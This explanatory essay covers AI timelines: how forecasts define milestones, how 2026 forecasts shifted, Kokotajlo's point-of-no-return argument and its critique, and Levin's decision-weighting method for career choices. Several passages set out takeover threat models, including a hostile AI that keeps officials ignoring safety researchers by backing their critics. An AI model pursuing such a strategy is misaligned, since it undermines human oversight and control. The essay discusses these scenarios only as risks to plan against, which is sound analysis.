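# AI timelines and the timing of the decisions that shape AI outcomes

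## What AI timelines are and what they are used for

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, such as matching human experts at nearly all mental work or doubling the pace of technological progress. Researchers, forecasting platforms, AI companies and independent writers publish them. More careful forecasts spread probability over many years, but those reported in newspapers usually name a single year. Planners want these forecasts because many plans take years to produce results. A student starting a doctorate in 2027 has reason to care whether very powerful AI is three years away or thirty, as does a foundation deciding how fast to spend its money.

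Some of the people who think hardest about AI timelines believe that planners who work backwards from the forecast date, the natural way to use a timeline, are asking the wrong question. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of early dates, argued in 2020 that planners should look for the point after which they can no longer affect the outcome. In 2026 Trevor Levin proposed forecasting when the important decisions will be made. Judging their case requires knowing what the dates in an ordinary timeline refer to, which varies a good deal between forecasters.

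### Milestones

The most familiar milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the range of mental work that people do. Forecasters define it differently. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A well-known survey by Grace and colleagues used a much higher standard, asking AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

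Transformative AI is a milestone defined by AI's effects on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. He gives examples instead of a test: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were misaligned with human ones, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because AI this capable will probably disrupt any plan that matures after it arrives.

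Full automation of AI research is a narrower milestone, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development without people. It gets so much attention because such systems might build their successors very quickly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several related milestones. At the "Automated Coder" milestone, the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

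The same people can place these milestones years apart. In July 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions from the public, gave a median of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. Two people who quote different dates may therefore not disagree. Even the labels "short timelines" and "long timelines" don't always work for comparing two people's forecasts. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected automated coding sooner than Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, but top-expert AI later than Lifland.

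Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The project admitted in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had previously been unclear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing progress. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely therefore has reason to expect later dates than the project's.

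### A median and the distribution behind it

Ord uses one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, as it stood in early 2026, to show how much a single number leaves out. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode, the most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, because most of the probability is spread over a long tail of later years. The median, the year by which such AI is as likely as not to exist, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

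Ord then divides the same forecast by US presidential terms. It puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on all later terms together. A planner who simply prepared for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord imagines a policymaker who finally grasps the distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen: it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range. This undersells the forecast, as Ord says, but he thinks it a better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five. (Ord does slip a little here. He reads a forecast of top-expert AI as a forecast of transformative AI, and those are different milestones.)

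Newspapers have made the cruder mistake of reporting the gap between two different statistics as a change of mind. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed several that had compared the most likely year from the 2025 scenario with a median-type figure from a newer model. Kokotajlo's median had moved, but from 2028 to the end of 2030.

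Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He spreads it so widely partly because well-informed people from different fields disagree, and a narrow range would treat it as very unlikely that some of them see things more clearly. His other reason is that many of those people hold broad distributions themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot.

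That comparison is Ord's best evidence, because all three answered the same question. He also cites surveys and collections of forecasts in which the 80% intervals span 50 years or more, but these cover a mix of milestones, so some of the spread between them comes from how the milestones are worded. His first reason is most persuasive to people who have no special knowledge of the subject. A forecaster who has studied it closely may feel justified in discounting the disagreement, as Ryan Greenblatt did in reply to Ord.

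### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the three forecasters' estimates as of August as follows.

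| Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Their early dates almost coincide and their late ones lie forty years apart, which a list of medians would hide.

The largest revision came in November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the extra speed. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless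 someone deliberately slows development substantially, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Other writers changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned both against plans that need the crucial events to happen in 2027 and against plans that need more time than that. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

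The strongest objection to the November revision concerns the step from automating AI research to outdoing experts in everything. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) pointed out that METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly dispute what comes after that. They expect AI to need data from other fields first, which an automated researcher cannot easily collect. METR's evidence gives someone who already believed in that bottleneck no reason to change their mind. A related difficulty, raised in a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page, is that even millions of virtual researchers may progress only as fast as someone can divide up their work and put it back together.

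Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, one of the figures in circulation, then by Tadepalli's calculation the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The two companies may well differ, and METR treated the staff polls behind the higher figures as loose evidence. But the first objection holds whatever the right number is. The November evidence supports a much earlier date for automated AI research, and reveals far less about when AI surpasses experts in everything else.

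Larger panels have been steadier than the small groups. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025. By July 2026, before METR's report came out, it had moved only seven months later. Over the nine months to spring 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) raised its expectations of how much impact AI will have by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by contrast, moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then later to the end of 2030, and has since moved earlier again. A ten-year plan based on his median would have needed several rewrites.

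### How forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

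Todd's examples of forecasts that underestimated AI progress include his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The worst error was a December 2024 forecast about mathematics, in which the median answer among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

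Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for several benchmarks with the results at the end of 2025 and found most of them fairly close. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear failure was Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace it had described. By August, the project had raised that figure to between 70% and 90%. So "almost everyone underestimated" is fair for the panels that Todd scored, but a planner could have found forecasters who were about right and a few who expected progress to be faster than it was.

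These scores cover forecasts of AI abilities and revenue over a year or two. Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI, and good calibration on next year's benchmarks may not carry over to it. AI gained abilities much faster than expected, but most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Whether a milestone has to be measurable

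This scoring depends on milestones that somebody can check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" precisely before it could estimate the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true, which it put at about 6%. Ord's transformative AI can't be checked this way, and one critic objected that his example thresholds differ from one another and that each is vague. People could dispute for years whether AI "could take over", and nobody has said how to tell the permanently unemployable from the unemployed. Such milestones would become less useful as the world approached them.

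Ord had partly anticipated this. His essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain above a group of hikers. From below, they can sensibly plan to rope up before they enter the cloud, though once inside they may not agree on when they entered. In his reply to the critic, Ord accepted that his thresholds are vague and could be crossed at different times, but said he knew of no precise ones that would serve his purpose. He wants to learn by when people need to have had their effect, for instance by when they must have solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims.

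Ord uses the milestone of AI doing 99% of remote jobs to illustrate the problem with precise milestones. The forecaster ends up worrying about the last 1%, such as jobs that people keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with the danger from AI. The planner also still needs a second forecast of how the date for remote jobs relates to the deadline for alignment.

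Ord's choice is better for planning, but the critic is right about checking forecasters, since no one will be able to say with confidence that Ord was wrong.

### Four dates

Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by "timelines." Planners who need a deadline for their own work mainly have to estimate four dates: when AI gains an ability, when somebody makes a decision that shapes the outcome, when it becomes too late to change course, and when the outcome arrives.

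Alexander gives separate estimates for three of them. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and humanity passes the point of no return, after which it could no longer stop a hostile AI, around the late 2030s or early 2040s. A reader who took 2031 as the deadline would be off by most of a decade. Even careful people confuse these dates: the AI Futures Project's own history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians lists 2030 as his median in November 2020, but the statement it was based on was about the point of no return.

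The date of the decision is the easiest to overlook because it can come long before the other three. Ord, considering whether to write another book, estimates that a book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This estimate assumes the book stays useful until transformative AI arrives. If the officials and executives it is meant to persuade decide two years earlier, the book loses more of its value, and a better forecast of AI's abilities would not have warned him of that.

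## The last moment to act

The United States inaugurated a president on 20 January 2025, but voters had decided on 5 November 2024 which party would take office. A campaigner who treated the inauguration as the deadline would have planned eleven weeks of work that could no longer change the result, unless somebody could overturn the count.

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), thought that people discussing their careers were using the wrong deadline for AI. They reasoned that if AI was going to take over soon, plans that took many years to pay off were a bad idea. Kokotajlo agreed, but by "takeover" people usually meant AI systems in firm political control of the world, ordering humans about and holding a monopoly on violence. He argued that they should instead forecast the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose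 the ability to reduce it significantly. This could come years before the milestones then in use, such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or the first doubling of world output within four years.

He credits Ord with the same idea about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for example, arrive so late that people may lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe long before it happens. Ord advised focusing on the period when people can still act.

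### Three ways to run out of time early

In Kokotajlo's first scenario, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and is keeping it contained because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will release unaligned systems. Only another unaligned system could oppose them. The AIs may need years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to stop them.

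The last moment to act depends on when the first system arrives, how far behind the rivals are, and how long it takes to persuade them. If the rivals are two years behind and persuasion takes one year, people can start persuading them as late as a year after the first system exists. If the rivals are only six months behind and persuasion still takes a year, the last chance to start is six months before the first system exists. A better forecast of when the first system will arrive would therefore help, but someone with only that forecast could still misjudge the last moment to start by a year or more in either direction.

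In the second scenario, companies have built many weak, narrow AI systems into the economy, but there is no superhuman AI. The narrow systems are starting to drive a slow takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own development over years. AI abilities improve much faster than methods for making AI safe. The systems make so much money that nobody can overcome the political opposition to slowing AI development or keeping AI out of positions of power. The people worried about AI wish they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

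This deadline depends on how quickly the AI industry gains money and political allies, so a forecast of AGI is of little use in finding it. I also expect it to be the least final of the three, since elections change governments and a serious accident could turn the public against the industry. "No return" seems too strong a term when acting has become much harder but may become easier again.

In the third scenario, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Powerful ideological factions have more money and data than the people worried about AI, so they have better persuasion tools. Politics becomes so tribal that no one can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI breaks up, or gets worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans.

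An AGI forecast would be misleading in this scenario, because the deadline would pass while AGI still looked far away. But the scenario depends on persuasion tools strong enough to ruin public reasoning, and the essay gives no evidence that anyone could build them. It also gives no probability for this scenario or the other two.

### Why economic growth may come too late as a signal

Kokotajlo made a fuller case two months later in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). At the time, many forecasters defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, for instance, defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

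Kokotajlo points out that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. They may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. He doubts that anyone can, and gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first.

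The last chance to prevent an AI takeover could come before AI transforms the economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but to transform the economy AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Taking power can also be faster. Economic growth speeds up only as companies design products, build factories and displace established competitors, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. And a hostile AI might not have to conquer anything at first. It would only need to keep officials ignoring the small group of people who could see the danger. Prominent people would probably be calling that group paranoid already, so the AI could support those critics.

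He also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone who waited for faster growth as a sign that Europe would dominate the world would have waited until it was much too late to prevent it.

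Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy and allows that the point of no return could come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. In a later review of the essay, he stood by the argument and said that the point of no return would probably come first.

I find this a convincing argument against using growth as a deadline, but it is weaker against the milestones that forecasters mostly use now. Full automation of AI research, for example, would probably come well before AI changed world growth, so a planner who uses it already has an earlier deadline. The point of no return could come even earlier, as it does in the second and third scenarios, but the cost and speed arguments no longer show that it will.

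### The falling ball

The main objection to the 2020 essay came from Zack M. Davis, who reviewed it for the *2020 Review*, part of an annual exercise in which users of the forum LessWrong judge how well older posts have held up. Davis agreed that people have to intervene before an outcome occurs, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world rather than a feature of somebody's plans.

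Davis gives the example of a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what will be used to stop it. Suppose it is a net that can hold a ball with momentum up to some limit *X*. A one-kilogram ball dropped from rest has momentum 9.8*t* after *t* seconds, so the net works until *t* = *X*/9.8. If *X* is 19.6, that is two seconds, and a net twice as strong would work until four. (Davis gives the limit in units of force, but the formula only works for momentum.) Because the point of no return depends on the net, nobody can work it out first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

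Kokotajlo wanted people to use the point of no return to choose between plans. But if its date depends on which plans are available, nobody can work out the date first and then test the plans against it.

Davis also doubted that influence disappears at any identifiable moment. On Davis's account, people concerned about AI lost some influence when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Someone with Kokotajlo's pessimism and short timelines should therefore think that most of the loss has already happened. The essay does say that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this might have begun already. Davis thought this should have been the main point instead of an afterthought, with the single date as a rough approximation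 to it.

Kokotajlo gave two replies in the discussion below the essay. In the first, he agreed and said he had never meant an objective date. The essay's opening sentence refers to what "we AI risk reducers" can do, so the point of no return was already relative to a particular group with a certain amount of influence. In the second, he said he measured the loss against the influence the group has now. The point of no return can't be mostly in the past, because it is by definition the time when the group loses most of whatever influence it still has.

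Davis was wary of the first reply, arguing that a writer who fully understood the problem would have written something that didn't invite the criticism. Another commenter defended the single date as a toy model, like asking whether someone blew up an asteroid soon enough for it to miss the Earth, rather than whether it has hit. The same commenter said that much depends on which actions count. If everything physically possible counts, there is almost never a point of no return, because somebody could always type the code for a safe superintelligence into a computer.

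### One date or many

In his replies, Kokotajlo specifies whose influence he means but not what those people are trying to do with it, which was the point of the nets example. The same group may run out of time for new research long before it runs out of time to lobby a government. Different groups also lose their chances at different times. In the first scenario, a safety researcher may have nothing useful left to do, while a head of government could still shut down the rivals' data centres.

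His second reply works for planning, since nobody can use influence they have already lost, but it makes the date of the point of no return hard to forecast. Suppose a group's influence halves every year and has "mostly" dried up once 90% of the present amount is gone. The point of no return is then about 3.3 years away. A year later, measured against the influence the group has left, it is still 3.3 years away, so a steady decline like this has no fixed point of no return. An election does have one, because ordinary voters lose nearly all their influence over the result on one day.

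The idea is therefore most useful where influence falls steeply. A steep fall is plausible in the first scenario, where everything depends on a few releases, and much less plausible in the second, where opposition builds up over years. Influence could also rise for a time. Kokotajlo thinks warning shots (smaller failures that people can learn from) and widespread alarm about AI are among the things that matter in the run-up to the point of no return. Either could give people worried about AI more influence than they have today.

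*On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) sets out one way to define the last moment to act precisely. An anonymous referee wrote in 2016 that the method determines when "greenhouse gas emissions must be reduced" to avoid crossing a temperature threshold with a given probability. The date depends on the action, the outcome to avoid and the acceptable chance of failure, so changing any of these should change the date.

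Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect politics, so the dates for AI will be much rougher. But a planner can still ask the same questions about a plan: what it is supposed to change, who has to be persuaded, and when those people will stop being able to act. Even in the election, the answers vary with the plan. Someone registering new voters has to finish about a month before election day in some states, and someone putting another candidate on the ballot has to start much earlier. A lawyer contesting a close count does most of the work after the polls close.

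The objection doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's warning that a plan can be too late even if it produces results before AI reaches the milestone. But a single date for the last moment to act works only as shorthand for one group with one kind of plan.

### Decisions after the milestone

Some important decisions come after the milestone, so treating its date as a deadline can also make people give up too early. In Kokotajlo's first scenario, the developer still has to decide whether to release a superhuman system after building it. In Alexander's most likely scenario, humanity can still stop a hostile AI for several years after AGI arrives, so governments and companies have that long to decide how much power to give AI systems that already exist. If humans stay in control, they will also have to decide how to use very capable AI and how to share the wealth it produces.

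These later decisions matter only if people still have the power to make them. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will have taken over before then should give work on them 70% of the value it would otherwise have. That discount is often smaller than the one people apply when they ignore everything after the arrival date. People worried about AI in 2026 may also have less influence by then, if world leaders and large institutions have taken up the problem. Levin's proposal accounts for both possibilities by dividing the importance of decisions between the periods before and after the milestone, then estimating how much a particular person could affect them in each.

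## A career choice: whether to take a master's degree

*Timelines to what?*, published in June 2026, proposes a new way of using AI timelines and explains it with the choice between taking a master's in public policy and going straight into an entry-level policy job. Its author, Trevor Levin, works on US AI policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose staff write Multiplier, the newsletter where the piece appeared. The choice is much like his own, as he is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree.

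Levin argues that people discussing timelines should by default ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, and should think of those decisions as spread over a period rather than tied to a single deadline. He also argues that each person should account for leverage, which is how much their own work would achieve if a given timeline turned out to be true. He combines these ideas in what he calls a DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

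His example is deliberately simple. The degree takes up all of 2027 and 2028, and the person has no impact while they study. It then makes them 40% more effective each year than they would have been without it, until the end of 2036. The boost ends there because the rest of their CV matters more by then. Their impact is otherwise the same every year.

### Counting the years before AI arrives

Suppose the person's median forecast for transformative AI is the end of 2033. If they start work in January 2027, they have seven years before it arrives. If they study first and start in January 2029, they have five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to seven years without the degree.

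Levin thinks a median is the wrong way to represent AI timelines for this decision. Following Ord's essay for Forethought, he instead uses a distribution over four-year periods, which he chose because policy careers often roughly follow presidential terms. With this distribution, taking the degree comes out only slightly better than skipping it.

Some illustrative figures, which are not Levin's but fit a median at the end of 2033, show how that can happen. Suppose the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived averages 95% over 2027 and 2028, 75% over the next four years and 48% over the four after that. The person can then expect 1.9 working years before AI arrives from the period 2027 to 2028, and 4.92 from the period 2029 to 2036. Going straight to work scores 6.82, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × 4.92, or 6.89. The chance that AI arrives before the median reduces the working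 years expected from 2029 on, but the chance that it arrives after the median makes up for nearly all of that loss. The working years expected from 2027 and 2028 can only be reduced, because both years come before the median.

All of Levin's calculations weigh the value of the work someone would miss in 2027 and 2028 by taking the degree against a 40% increase in the value of their work from 2029 to 2036. Taking the degree is therefore better if the later work, without that increase, would be worth more than 2.5 times the earlier work.

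### Counting decisions instead

Both of these calculations treat transformative AI as the end of useful work. Levin thinks that is a mistake, because people have probably already made some of the most important decisions and will make others after transformative AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect many of the later decisions to come close together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, along with many choices that are hard to reverse.

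Levin mostly defers on dates to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt's views imply about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. In a conversation with Levin, he endorsed placing something like 15% of the total importance of decisions that shape AI outcomes before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. If that importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point is the end of 2034, nearly four years after the median for full automation.

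Someone who goes straight to work can influence decisions worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points, while taking the degree means missing the first 15 but multiplying the remaining 45 by 1.4, for a total of 63. Levin calls this a more decisive win, though the margin is only 5%.

Levin explains the result by saying that the years after 2028 matter more than 2027 and 2028. That is true of the totals, but not obviously of each year. If all 15 points belong to 2027 and 2028, those years are worth 7.5 points each, and the next four are worth 6.25 each. His explanation holds year by year only if at least 2.5 of the 15 points belong to decisions made before 2027. He may well believe that, since he thinks some important decisions have already been made. But then the example credits the person with influencing decisions made before they started work, and without that credit the degree should win by more, 63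 to 57.5.

### Adding leverage

The analysis so far has assumed that a year of work counts the same whether AI arrives early or late. Levin, drawing on Greenblatt, argues that work achieves more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have taken up the problem by then and it is easier to aim at the right companies, techniques and political leaders if they already exist. Ord advises planning for a wide range of dates, but he agreed in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that work on short timelines is more neglected and more concrete.

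Levin therefore multiplies the importance of the period before 2029 by three and the importance of everything after 2036 by a third. He then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

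Going straight to work now scores 87. Taking the degree gives up the first 44 points and multiplies the points from the next two periods by 1.4, for a score of about 61. Levin compares this to fighting a fire, where arriving at once with a weaker hose is better than arriving late with a stronger one.

He is not telling everyone to avoid master's degrees, although he probably won't go back to his own. He also isn't sure that people working on AI safety currently divide their effort very differently from what these weights imply they should.

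### What would reverse the answer

Levin doesn't say how much his numbers would have to change to give a different answer. The calculations below use his figures, but he didn't make them.

The leverage weight for the years before 2029 is by far the most uncertain. With a weight of 1, taking the degree is slightly better, but skipping it is better once the weight exceeds 1.2. Skipping is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks their work would achieve even a quarter more in that period. Using a weight of 3 instead of 1 accounts for the whole change from a slight advantage for the degree to a large disadvantage. The weight of one third for the period after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree has stopped helping by then.

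The degree's 40% boost is much closer to its tipping point. To be worth taking, the degree has to raise yearly impact by at least a third if leverage is equal in every period, and double it under Levin's weights. Levin assumed the 40% to make the example work, and a real applicant would have to estimate it. As a very rough yardstick, Georgetown CEW, a research centre on education and the workforce, puts the earnings premium of US graduate degrees over bachelor's degrees at 28%. With a 28% boost, the degree would lose by 60 to 57.6 even without leverage weights. But pay is a poor measure of impact, and that average covers every field. For someone whose preferred employer won't hire people without a master's, the boost could be far more than 40%.

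The result is also fairly robust to changes in when the important decisions are made. At a weight of 3, the share of importance before 2029 would have to fall from 15% to about 6% for the degree to be the better choice, if the difference moved to after 2036. If the difference moved to 2029–2036 instead, a fall to 7% would be enough.

### What a better forecast would be worth

How useful a better forecast is for this choice depends on what the person already believes about leverage. If the 2029–2036 share stays at 45%, taking the degree is the worse choice whenever the share before 2029, multiplied by its weight, exceeds 18%. The threshold for the pre-2029 share is therefore 6% at a weight of 3, 9% at a weight of 2, and 18% with no extra weight.

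Someone who accepts Levin's weight of 3 could ignore most news about timelines. Greenblatt's update in the spring of 2026, from around 15% to about 26% for full automation by the end of 2028, was large by the standards of these forecasts. Suppose his forecast had instead fallen by the same proportion, and the importance of the years before 2029 had fallen with it, from 15% to just under 9%. Going straight to work would still have been the better choice. In fact, his forecast and Kokotajlo's, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, both moved earlier, which strengthens the case for going straight to work.

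For somebody who gives every period equal leverage, the answer is much less secure. A rise from 15% to just over 18% would reverse it, and forecasts often move by more than that. In the Redwood Research post about his spring update, Greenblatt called his guesses unstable and said that a little more thought had moved him moderately towards longer timelines within the past week. A person following those forecasts might have changed their mind about the degree several times before the application deadline.

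Either person could expect a better result by learning more before deciding, and economists call this expected improvement the value of information. Suppose a perfect forecast could reveal whether the share before 2029 is 4% or 26%, each equally likely beforehand. With a weight of 3, someone without the forecast goes straight to work and expects 90 points (before rescaling). With the forecast, they switch to the degree in the 4% case, which raises their expected score to 93, a gain of about 3%. With equal leverage the gain is larger, from 63 to 67, or about 6%.

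Suppose the same person, with equal leverage, is unsure whether the degree would raise their yearly impact by 80% or not at all. Finding out would raise their expected score from 63 to 70.5, a 12% gain. These ranges are made up, and the gain depends on them. The comparison still matters in practice because the person can learn more about the degree's value. They can ask employers whether they hire people without the degree and ask recent graduates what it got them, but nobody can do the equivalent for the date of transformative AI.

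### Whether the weight should be three

Levin got the weights by crudely adapting the median answers to a slightly different question in a survey his employer ran internally in 2024. He says they may well be totally wrong, but thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as the arguments for lower ones. The person deciding about the degree needs to know whether their own work would achieve more before 2029, and they can't learn that from the survey. Whether the true figure is 2 or 5 doesn't affect their decision, because both are above the tipping point of 1.2. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on who is acting and which problem they are working on. Some people should therefore use a weight below 1, which makes the case for the degree stronger for them than it was before Levin brought in leverage.

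A footnote of Levin's also suggests that 3 is too high for a master's degree. He says that research aimed at long timelines has two disadvantages, since more people will be working on the problem by then and the researcher has to guess what the situation will look like. A degree has only the first disadvantage, because a graduate can work on whatever turns out to matter. His weight of 3 is meant to reflect both. If they contributed equally, crowding alone would justify a weight of about 1.7 (the square root of 3), which is still well above 1.2, so the degree would still be the worse choice.

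A more serious difficulty is that the weights and the importance figures apply to different things. Greenblatt's 15% is for decisions made in a certain period, while Levin's arguments for the weight of 3 are about worlds in which transformative AI arrives early. Forethought also defines leverage as expected impact given a particular timeline. A decision in 2028 can matter a great deal even if AI doesn't arrive until 2034, but it shouldn't get the extra weight for early arrival. If AI arrives in 2028, many of the resulting decisions will come in 2029 or 2030, and those should get the extra weight.

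Suppose that 9 of the 15 points before 2029 come from worlds in which AI arrives by then, and 6 from worlds in which it arrives between 2029 and 2036. Suppose also that the 45 points for 2029 to 2036 split into 10 from early-arrival worlds and 35 from later-arrival worlds. Applying the weights to worlds gives 9 × 3 + 6 = 33 points for the period before 2029 and 10 × 3 + 35 = 65 for the period after. Going straight to work then scores 98 and the degree scores 91, so the margin in favor of work is 7%, down from Levin's 30%. If only 5 of the first 15 points came from early-arrival worlds, the degree would score one point higher than going straight to work.

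These splits are invented, and Levin might reasonably put more of the early importance in worlds where AI arrives early. But he would have to estimate the split to know whether his conclusion holds. Estimating it looks like the most important correction to the method, and it requires the forecaster to make a separate table of importance by period for each possible arrival date.

The calculation may also count leverage twice. In principle, importance and leverage are separate. If the decisions of 2028 and 2034 are equally important, but a hundred people are trying to influence the earlier ones and ten thousand the later ones, each person has much more leverage in 2028. In practice, someone asked how important the decisions of 2028 will be may already be thinking about how unsettled things will be then and how much a few well-placed people could do. If Greenblatt had some of this in mind when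 he agreed to 15%, multiplying by 3 counts leverage again. Levin could reduce this risk by first asking how much the outcome would differ if a period's decisions went well instead of badly, and then asking how likely one more person is to change them.

### Whether anyone can measure importance

The importance figures have even less support than the weights. Levin reports that one researcher, in one conversation, "endorsed something like" these numbers. We can't tell from a single set of figures how much other well-informed people would disagree. Asking twenty of them separately would be useful, particularly to see how many put the share before 2029 below 6%.

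But asking more people wouldn't make the answers checkable. After 2028, anyone will be able to check whether AI systems had fully automated AI research by then, but not what share of the outcome people settled before 2029, because that depends on what would have happened if they had decided differently. Even with the archives open, historians still disagree about how much of the First World War was settled in July 1914 and how much by the alliances and war plans of earlier decades.

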